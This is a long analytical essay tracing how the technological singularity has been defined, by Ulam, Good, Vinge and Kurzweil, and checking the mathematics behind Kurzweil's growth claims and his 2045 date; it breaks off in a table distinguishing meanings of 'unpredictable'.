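# What counts as a technological singularity: Kurzweil's definition and definitions based on unpredictability

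## Where did the word "singularity" come from?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by technology. Some writers define it as a period of extremely fast technological change, others as the arrival of minds more intelligent than any human's, and others as a point past which nobody can usefully forecast. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. They borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it has fairly exact meanings.

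### The mathematical and physical meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, or where it loses some regular property that it has everywhere nearby. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero, 1/x grows without limit, and at zero it has no value. The absolute value |x| has a milder singularity at the same point, where its value is 0 but its graph has a sharp corner and therefore no slope.

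Functions of complex numbers can have a more erratic kind of singularity, called an essential singularity. The textbook example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. Within any distance of 0, however small, the function takes every nonzero complex value infinitely often, so it approaches neither a single value nor infinity as z approaches 0.

Physicists use the word "singularity" for a place where quantities in a theory become infinite. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, there is one at the centre of a black hole. If the black hole does not rotate, the tidal force that stretches a falling object grows as 1/r³, where r is the distance from the centre, so it is infinite at r = 0. Most physicists take this to mean that the theory fails there and that a better one would give a finite value.

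The event horizon is a surface around the singularity at the centre. Nothing inside it can escape, not even light. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it lies about three kilometres from the centre. The tidal force at the horizon is finite, and an astronaut falling into a large enough black hole would cross the horizon without feeling anything unusual. The horizon matters to observers outside because they cannot learn about anything that happens inside.

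Writers on technology often confuse the singularity at the centre of a black hole with the event horizon around it. At the singularity, the physics or our theory of it breaks down regardless of the observer, whereas the horizon limits what an outside observer can learn. Strictly speaking, someone who says that the future beyond a certain date is hidden from us is describing a horizon.

### Why exponential growth has no singularity

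Exponential growth never reaches a singularity, although much of the writing on the subject appeals to it. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows continuously at 10% a year, its rate of change is always a tenth of its current size (dx/dt = 0.1x), so x = e^(0.1t) after t years. It doubles every 6.9 years, reaching about 2.7 after ten years and about 22,000 after a hundred, and it is finite at every later date.

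If we square the x on the right-hand side, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x². The quantity still starts out growing at 10% a year, but its percentage growth rate is now 0.1x, which rises as x rises. By the time the quantity has doubled, it is growing at 20% a year. The solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.1t), and in year ten the denominator reaches zero.

| Year | Growth at a steady 10% (dx/dt = 0.1x) | Growth that speeds up with size (dx/dt = 0.1x²) |
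|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

The first doubling in the right-hand column takes five years, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and any power of x above 1 produces one. With x^1.01 in place of x², the quantity still becomes infinite, but not until year 1,000.

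No real stock of machines or money becomes infinite. If historical data fitted the right-hand column, the sensible conclusion would be that growth must slow, or the equation must stop applying, before the date when the equation's value becomes infinite. An exponential has no such date, however steep it is, so an author who places a singularity on one needs another reason for choosing a particular year.

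### Ulam's report of von Neumann

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) recalls a conversation between the two men about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. In Ulam's paraphrase, these seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

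This sentence is the only record of the conversation, and Ulam did not say when in his 25-year friendship with von Neumann it took place. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks elsewhere in the same paragraph but not here, so it is uncertain which of the two men came up with "singularity". The phrasing at least came from Ulam and not from an editor, because the sentence is already in the draft he sent to Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, which is among the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958).

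Later writers have read a good deal into von Neumann's remark. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* credits him with speaking of a looming "event horizon", which is the confusion described above; Ulam wrote of a singularity. The remark as Ulam reported it mentions only accelerating progress and an end to human affairs in their familiar form, not a superhuman mind. Von Neumann was interested in thinking machines, though. By Ulam's account, von Neumann's great unfinished project in his last years was a theory of automata, which drew on an interest in the nervous system.

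The remark does not quite contain unpredictability either. Someone could believe that human affairs could not continue as we know them and still have a clear idea of what would replace them. There is a hint of unpredictability a page later, where Ulam writes that von Neumann drew on an enormous knowledge of history to forecast political events through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function from a region where its values are known to a larger region, and no such extension can pass through an essential singularity. Readers of a mathematical journal might well have connected the two phrases and taken a singularity in history to be the point where extrapolation from the past stops working. Ulam did not draw that connection, though, and it would be rash to attribute it to von Neumann.

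### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a superhuman mind came from a different source, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war. The argument that made him famous in this field, published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), does not use the word "singularity".

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

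Good answered two objections. One came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The other came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of average intelligence would be a waste of money, but argued that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the price.

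The weak point in Good's argument is the step from "better machines" to "explosion". If each machine is twice as able as the one that designed it, and every generation takes a year to design the next, ability grows exponentially and there is no singularity in the mathematical sense. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years and there is a singularity. If the gains shrink from one generation to the next, ability may level off. Good's definition of ultraintelligence is compatible with all three cases, and he offered no growth equation to decide between them.

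Good had considered whether machine intelligence would level off. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), Good allowed that it might have a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that there was none. This version starts with a less intelligent machine, one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. More money would buy the equivalent of a human baby, and a little more would buy "the baby Newton". People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design, and science would then develop explosively. A note to the essay explains "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which describes great speed but not infinite speed or growth.

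Good's predictions of when an ultraintelligent machine would be built were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. In the later paper he also hinted that we can't foresee the outcome. He wrote that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way", and asked "who am I to guess" the principles on which ultraintelligent machines will design their successors.

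### Vinge gives the idea its name

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he dated the first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel discussion. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

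In *Omni*, Vinge argued that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", after which the world would be far beyond our understanding. He compared this transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and called both impenetrable, although it is a black hole's horizon, rather than its centre, that blocks the view from outside.

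Vinge's evidence was the trouble science-fiction writers were having. He said that nobody could extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future anymore. To set a story more than a century ahead, an author had to put a nuclear war in between, so that progress would be delayed enough for the world to stay intelligible. Vinge was a science-fiction writer himself, describing the difficulties of his own trade, and his evidence doesn't show whether forecasters with other methods would do any better.

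Ten years later, Vinge (1993) presented Ulam's sentence alongside Good's argument in *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. The talk also described the coming change as "an exponential runaway", which is mathematically loose because an exponential has no point at which it runs away.

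Vinge emphasized different things at different times. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University quotes, he said he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2001 interview, he said the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than a human. These explanations are compatible because Vinge usually presented the smarter mind as the cause and the unknowability as its effect. The 2001 interview also credits von Neumann with saying that the future would become unknowable, which is more than Ulam reported.

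Meanwhile, other people had picked up the word and changed its meaning. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character explains the Singularity, with a garbled credit to Vinge, as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. The passage, one of the early uses in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, does not mention intelligence greater than our own. Six years after *Omni*, the term was again close to what Ulam had described. In 2005 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much wider public with *The Singularity Is Near*, which dates the event to 2045 and defines it largely by the pace and depth of technological change.

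The dictionary's definition reflects this history. It first defines the singularity as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, then narrows that to the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence, and then adds the transition to posthumanity. An author who wants a more precise definition has to decide whether to base it on the speed of change, the kind of mind that drives it, or the unpredictability of what comes next. These don't always occur together. People of ordinary intelligence might advance technology faster than their institutions could follow. A superhuman mind might work slowly, or do more or less what its makers expected. A war or an epidemic can make the future unpredictable without any new technology.

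## What does Kurzweil mean by the singularity?

Kurzweil has described the singularity in several ways over more than two decades. His best-known definition comes from *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines it there as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". This definition sets two conditions, the pace of change and the depth of its impact, and doesn't mention intelligence.

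Kurzweil introduces superhuman intelligence two pages later, as both the cause and the result of the rapid change. He expects machines to match human intelligence and people to merge with the machines. The merged minds would then develop technology, including better minds, far faster than biological brains can. He calls the singularity the culmination of this merger.

### Is it a definition by superhuman intelligence?

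Kurzweil's other descriptions differ in emphasis. *The Singularity Is Near* also describes the singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions" through merger with machines, which defines it entirely by the growth of intelligence. In a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil says that machines will match and then far exceed human intelligence, and that people will merge with their technology. He calls all of this "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow.

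An imaginary case shows how far these descriptions differ. Suppose that people of ordinary intelligence, with very good tools, changed technology fast enough to transform human life forever. That would satisfy the 2005 definition, but Kurzweil doesn't think it could happen, because he expects change to accelerate until unenhanced humans can't think fast enough to keep it going.

Kurzweil treats superhuman intelligence as a necessary cause of the singularity, but not a sufficient one. He expects machines to reach the human level by 2029 and to pass it almost at once, yet he dates the singularity to 2045. If someone built a machine more intelligent than any human and daily life carried on much as before for ten years, the singularity would not yet have happened by his definition. Good and Vinge considered the arrival of such a machine the decisive event.

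Kurzweil gets the date 2045, though, by estimating how much machine intelligence people will be producing by then, not from the pace of change. He claims that the general rate of innovation doubles every decade, but that doesn't single out 2045. Technology would advance about 11 times as fast in 2035 as in 2000, 23 times as fast in 2045, and 45 times as fast in 2055. Because he bases the date on intelligence, his account is in practice closer to a definition by superhuman intelligence than the famous sentence suggests.

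Kurzweil expects this intelligence to be ours. He argues that biological intelligence has an effectively fixed capacity, while machine intelligence at least doubles every year. If implants began with a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubled yearly, they would match the brain in ten years and exceed it a thousandfold in twenty. He imagines billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, entering the brain through its capillaries and linking neurons to computers. He thinks the result would still be a human civilization, and that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological".

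That claim depends on using the word "human" in a broad sense. By 2100, Kurzweil estimates, the non-biological part of our intelligence will exceed what unaided brains can do by a factor of trillions of trillions. He expects these intelligences to be devoted to the wishes of people who decline to merge, which will take only a trivial share of the intelligences' attention. A reader who doesn't consider such minds human will see much the same outcome as Good did, with human intelligence left far behind.

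### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) expects all this because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. The law starts from a feedback loop in which each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next stage, which therefore arrives sooner. Engineers, for example, now use computers to design faster computers. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Stone tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by the year 1000 a fundamental change of technique took a century or two.

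Kurzweil claims that exponential growth continues across a series of methods, even though no single method sustains it. Each method follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens as the method approaches its limits. When one flattens, engineers move to another, and the S-curves join into a continuing exponential. Computing had passed through five methods by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil forecast that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would flatten in the same way and end by 2019. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth method.

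Critics object that exponential growth always runs into limits, as it eventually did for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil agrees that there are limits but thinks they are very far away. He estimates that physics would let a one-kilogram computer perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, compared with about 10¹⁶ for the human brain. That leaves plenty of room for growth, but it doesn't show that engineers will always find the next method in time. Four successful changes of method in one industry are little evidence for what Kurzweil calls a law.

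Kurzweil also claimed that the growth rate of computing was itself growing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and got a line that curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

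His mathematical model of this has three quantities. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and N is total spending on computing. V is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to all the computing being done, which is N times V. If N is constant, the growth of W is proportional to W, and we get an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then lets N grow exponentially as well, at some rate r:

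dW/dt = c·e^(rt)·W, which gives W = W₀·exp[(c/r)(e^(rt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. The essay's general formula, (b^(ct))^(dt), contains a slip, because it simplifies to b^(cdt²), whose growth rate rises only linearly. But the curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data is a true double exponential. Its doubling time is about four years in 1900, a little over two years in 1950, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

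Even a double exponential is finite at every date. But Kurzweil says that spending rises *because* computers become more cost-effective, and his equation leaves this out by making N depend only on time. If N depended on W, W would grow at a rate proportional to a power of W greater than 1, and the model would have a finite-time singularity, meaning that W would become infinite at a finite date.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

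Kurzweil's most quoted figure is for innovation in general. In *The Six Epochs*, he says the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress", measured at the rate of the early 2000s, or about a thousand times as much as the twentieth century.

The figure follows from his assumption that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, the rate t years later is 2^(t/10). Total progress over the century is the area under this curve from t = 0 to t = 100, which is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. The same calculation for the twentieth century gives 14.4 years, where he says "about twenty". The ratio between the two centuries is 1,024, as he says.

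Kurzweil seems to have reached his higher totals by applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. This gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress for this century and 10 × (1 + ½ + … + 1/512), or almost exactly 20, for the last one. The same method would explain his remark that a hundred years of progress will take only 25 calendar years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. If the rate doubled smoothly over each decade, that progress would take 30 calendar years.

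A 40% error matters little in a claim of a thousandfold increase. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress. Running the doubling backwards shows the difficulty. The whole of 1903, when the Wright brothers first flew, would contain less than half a day of progress at the 2000 rate, and all of human history before 1900 would contain about five days. Kurzweil could reply that the doubling time used to be longer, since he also holds that the acceleration has sped up. In that case, the twentieth century contained more than 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate (he gives 25 in his 2001 essay), and a fixed doubling time of ten years is the wrong formula for either century.

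### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil bases the date on a separate calculation about computing, which requires an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. He takes three estimates from work on parts of the nervous system and scales each up to the whole brain.

- The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in the retina. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that piece of retina, so the whole brain comes to about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
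- Lloyd Watts, who built simulations of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. At least a thousandth of the brain's neurons do this job, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
- A simulation of part of the cerebellum at the University of Texas needed 10⁸ calculations per second for 10,000 neurons. For the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 10¹⁵.

To be cautious, Kurzweil uses a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one person. He multiplies it by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ calculations per second for the whole human race, then compares this total with the computing power that people will buy in a year.

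| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| New capacity per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New capacity as a multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

Kurzweil says the singularity will not happen in the early 2030s, because matching human capacity is not yet a profound expansion of our intelligence. He bases his date for the singularity on a billionfold increase, which he does consider profound.

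AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by a group that researches AI forecasts, questions why the threshold should be a billion. If people began adding the equivalent of every human brain on Earth each year in the early 2030s, that would surely be disruptive already. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. That seems right, and it makes 2045 the latest plausible date rather than the predicted one. AI Impacts also notes that the calculation should count all the hardware in use, not just the hardware produced in a year, though the two would be similar if machines last only a few years.

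Kurzweil argues that the date of the singularity hardly depends on his estimate of how much computing the brain needs. If the brain needed a thousand times more than he thinks, the singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about 15 years, and a factor of a billion by about 21.

These delays fit poorly with the table, however, where the capacity that $1,000 buys rises by a factor of a billion in roughly 13 years. By his own figures, that should take about 21. The calculation works better from his more optimistic figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ calculations per second, which assumes specialized chips and the use of idle computers across the internet. With either figure, the date depends much more on how fast computing improves than on the size of the brain. Over 13 years, capacity grows by a factor of about 700,000 if it doubles every eight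 months, but by less than 900 if it doubles every sixteen.

### A break that only some people would see

Kurzweil said in 2001, 2005 and 2024 that growth rates will stay finite, although the name "singularity" suggests infinite progress. He expects the curve of progress to look almost vertical, but only to people whose minds have not changed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, instead takes the name to mean that the rate of progress increases towards infinity.

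He explains this in *The Six Epochs* with a thought experiment about a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium to them. They would use some of that time to make themselves even more intelligent. Once they were thinking a million times faster, they would do a century of work in an hour.

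To an outside observer, a century of inventions would arrive in an hour or two, but the scientists would live through it at roughly the pace we are used to. The break in history is therefore relative to the observer, as a black hole's horizon is, and a person could avoid it by being enhanced early enough to keep up.

At the end of the same chapter, Kurzweil writes that some would say we cannot see past the event horizon, and that this is "one reason" for the name "singularity". He has found it difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond the horizon, and he thinks we can still make meaningful statements about life on the other side. In the questions and answers about the book, he points out that physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes without having been inside one.

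Physicists can do that because they have a well-tested theory of gravity whose equations apply on both sides of the horizon. Kurzweil relies instead on the law of accelerating returns. He compares it to the physics of gases, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the pressure of the whole gas is easy to calculate. Similarly, he says, we cannot tell which company or design will succeed, but we can forecast how much computing a dollar will buy. If the law holds, it justifies forecasts of that kind. But we can't use it to predict what minds with so much computing power will want, and his more specific claims about life after the singularity, such as that these minds will revere their biological ancestors, don't follow from it.

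### The milestone charts

Kurzweil argues that acceleration began long before computing and extends beyond it. Most of his evidence comes from a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots landmarks from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each landmark occurred, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

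Critics have objected that Kurzweil chose the landmarks himself, and that anyone who makes such a list will remember recent events in finer detail than remote ones. The shape of his line strengthens this objection. A straight line on these axes means that the time from one landmark to the next is a fixed fraction of the time from the first of them to the present. Exponential acceleration would not produce a straight line. At both ends of Kurzweil's chart, the next landmark falls about halfway between the previous one and his own time. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and complex cells followed two billion years later. The personal computer came just under thirty years before the book, and the World Wide Web followed fourteen years later.

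Taken literally, such a series has infinitely many landmarks before the present, so it puts a finite-time singularity at about 2005 rather than 2045. The simpler explanation is that the line reflects how people remember. A historian in 1900 might have listed the origin of life, farming, writing, printing, the steam engine, the telegraph and the telephone, and would have drawn much the same line, ending in 1900.

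Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his selection. He combined fifteen lists from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend, though the line was thicker. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events on these lists into 28 clusters, which also followed the trend.

Combining lists from different compilers answers the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself. It averages out each compiler's quirks, but it can't remove a bias that they all share, and all of them were looking back from roughly the same date. Modis himself did not accept Kurzweil's conclusion and has argued that the growth of complexity itself follows an S-curve and will slow down. The record of computing prices is better evidence of acceleration, because anyone can decide in advance what to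 measure, but it covers only one technology over about a century.

### The knee of the curve

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the point at which exponential growth turns explosive, and he marked the knee on a graph. An exponential curve has no such point, because where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Suppose we plot a quantity that doubles every year, with a vertical axis just tall enough for the final value. The curve stays in the bottom tenth of the graph until about three years before the end, and then shoots up. If we extend the graph by twenty years and rescale the axis, the curve is nearly flat where it used to shoot up, and the bend appears twenty years later.

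This objection only partly applies to Kurzweil's own definition of the knee. He defines it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, which depends on the people watching as well as on the curve. He tells a story about a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake. The pads double every few days, and seven doublings later they have covered the whole lake and killed the fish. The growth rate stayed the same while he was away, but the change became dramatic because the lake has a fixed size.

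A knee in this sense is real if the growth can be compared with something fixed. For machine intelligence, the obvious comparison is the human brain. But Kurzweil expects machines to pass the brain around 2029, so a knee at that point would not support his date of 2045 for the singularity. Without a fixed comparison, the past looks flat and the future steep from every date on an exponential. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says that we entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s, nearly two decades after he first saw the knee arriving.

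### Is computing power intelligence?

To arrive at 2045, Kurzweil adds up calculations per second and treats the total as intelligence, but intelligence depends on how the calculations are organized. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimates that the particles in a one-kilogram rock perform the equivalent of about 10⁴² calculations per second, far more than a brain, yet the rock does nothing useful with them.

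He agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". In 2001 he thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy the brain. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and that researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He also argued that the brain's initial design could not be hopelessly complicated, since the human genome compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the program for Microsoft Word. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s.

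AI Impacts replies that in this argument Kurzweil shows software improving quickly in some sense, but never compares its progress with that of hardware or measures it in years. He therefore has no grounds for saying that the two will be ready together. AI Impacts thinks Kurzweil and critics such as Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disagree mainly about how fast scientists are coming to understand the brain.

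The critics were right about the brain, since neuroscientists did not have working models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. AI still advanced, by a route that Kurzweil had mentioned in 2001 but ranked lower. He wrote that engineers would train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all of the world's literature, and he expected computers to be reading on their own in the 2010s. The language models of the 2020s were developed in roughly this way, which weakens the software objection to his forecast of human-level machines.

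The objection still applies to the step from human-level machines to the singularity. Kurzweil has to assume that a billion times the calculations of all human brains would amount to something like a billion times the intelligence. A thousand people have a thousand times the brain capacity of one person and can do more, but nobody would call them a thousand times as intelligent. Kurzweil offers no rule for converting capacity into intelligence. Without one, the billionfold increase describes only the amount of hardware, not how much it would change human life.

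### What he has kept and what he has changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil made the merger of humans and machines part of the definition. He writes that we will connect our brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave us. This will expand our intelligence and consciousness so profoundly that it is hard to comprehend, he says, and "this event is what I mean by the Singularity". The singularity is now an event instead of a period, and its definition no longer includes rapid change. This version defines the singularity by superhuman intelligence, as long as that intelligence belongs to people who have merged with machines.

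Kurzweil is also more cautious than he was in 2005 about what we can foresee beyond the singularity. He now calls "singularity" a metaphor, which he uses because it captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our present intelligence. He writes that we cannot say with confidence what life will be like afterwards, though he expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. In an interview that the NZ Herald carried, he said of anything that outstrips the brain by a factor of thousands or millions that "we can't anticipate what it is going to do".

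Kurzweil has not changed his dates. When Science Friday, an American radio programme, asked about 2045 after the new book came out, he answered, "I'm sticking with that prediction". He also kept 2029 for human-level AI, though he said it would probably come sooner. Many AI experts once thought 2029 absurdly early. By the time he finished the book, the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus had at times been as early as 2026, which he noted put him among the slower forecasters. MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports a lecture in which he said that by 2045 we will have "fully merged with AI" and our intelligence will expand a millionfold. The Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported the same forecast in September 2026, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

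Kurzweil has changed the assumptions behind his 2045 date, though. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, and he now expects the nanobots that would link brains to computers in the 2030s. He also predicted in 2005 that one year's new machines would have a billion times the intelligence of the whole human race, whereas he now predicts that an enhanced person will have a million times the intelligence of their biological brain.

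The biggest change is in Kurzweil's account of how computing grows. In the 2001 essay and the 2005 book, he said that the growth rate was itself rising, with a doubling time of about a year and falling. In the 2024 book, he draws the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth. He says a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which works out to one doubling every sixteen months. Doubling every year would have multiplied the amount by more than 200,000.

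At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ calculations per second until about 2080. A millionfold expansion for ten billion people needs only a thousandth of the capacity in the original calculation. If spending were the trillion dollars a year that Kurzweil assumed, the computers produced each year would reach that capacity in the 2060s. Each tenfold rise in spending would make either date four or five years earlier. For the singularity to arrive in 2045, spending would have to be much higher, growth would have to accelerate again, or the singularity would have to take less computing than Kurzweil thought in 2005.

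## What does it mean to define the singularity by unpredictability?

Some writers define the singularity by unpredictability, as a sharp loss of the ability to foresee what comes next. Kurzweil, by contrast, thinks we can say a good deal about life after the singularity. Vinge supplied most of the vocabulary for the unpredictability view, although he didn't quite hold it himself.

### Vinge's argument, step by step

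Vinge set out his reasoning most fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the written version of his NASA talk. He began with a forecast that technology would soon produce minds of greater than human intelligence, and he named four routes to them:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman mind.
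- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had been improving at a remarkably steady rate. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

An animal can adapt to a new problem, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out every variation in the real world. People can ask "what if" and try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that ran such trials at far higher speeds to be as different from past humans as we are from the lower animals. These minds would speed up progress, including progress in building better minds, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge thought that changes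 people had believed might take a million years, if they ever came, would probably arrive within a century.

Vinge concluded that we would reach a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He didn't say which models he meant, and whether his conclusion holds depends on that. A forecaster who projects the past rate of invention into the future assumes that inventors will still have human brains, so superhuman inventors would make the forecast useless. An astronomer's table of eclipses would still be accurate unless those inventors changed the Moon's orbit.

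Vinge's evidence was again the experience of science-fiction writers, who increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spread over a few planets seemed to belong to a time after humans. Vinge had met this problem early in his career. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence, and the important sequel would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on advanced AI, quotes him recalling that he tried something similar and that the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

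For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, and unpredictability was only a consequence. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, we would get only a glut of technical riches. A war that made the future unpredictable would therefore not be a singularity. The arrival of a superhuman mind would be one even if forecasters could still predict what came next, although Vinge would then have been wrong about its effects.

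Other definitions give unpredictability a bigger role. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists four conditions: a radical break in history, AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans, a transition of at most about a decade, and outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". By that definition, a superhuman takeover that went exactly as forecast would not be a singularity. A definition based on unpredictability alone does not require a superhuman mind.

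### From "unknowable" to "less knowable"

Vinge later used milder wording. In a talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) explained the name by analogy with mathematics and physics. The rules change profoundly at his singularity, though nothing has to become infinite, and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

"Less knowable" leaves room for forecasts that "unknowable" would rule out. The talk compared the singularity with fire, agriculture and the printing press, and suggested that the closest analogy might be the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom.

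Vinge also distinguished two speeds of transition. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. People would suddenly lose the ability to predict the future in a hard takeoff, but in a soft one that ability might decline so gradually that no particular year stood out.

The stronger version persists in other people's accounts of Vinge. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarizes a Vinge talk as forecasting a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable". More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* says that Vinge used the term for a point beyond which we cannot conceive of life. But the passage it then quotes says that creatures smarter than humans will drive the world and that the human race will "no longer be at center stage". That is a different claim,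 because people who know they have lost their central position can still foresee quite a lot.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several kinds of ignorance.

| Meaning | Example | What would remove the ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown now | Whether a new bridge design will carry a certain load, before anyone has done the calculation | More evidence or more work |
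| Unknowable in principle | The moment when a radioactive atom will decay | Nothing, on the usual view of quantum physics |
| Incomprehensible even if described | The blueprint of a modern air conditioner, for a reader in the eleventh century | Learning the missing science, if the reader is able to |
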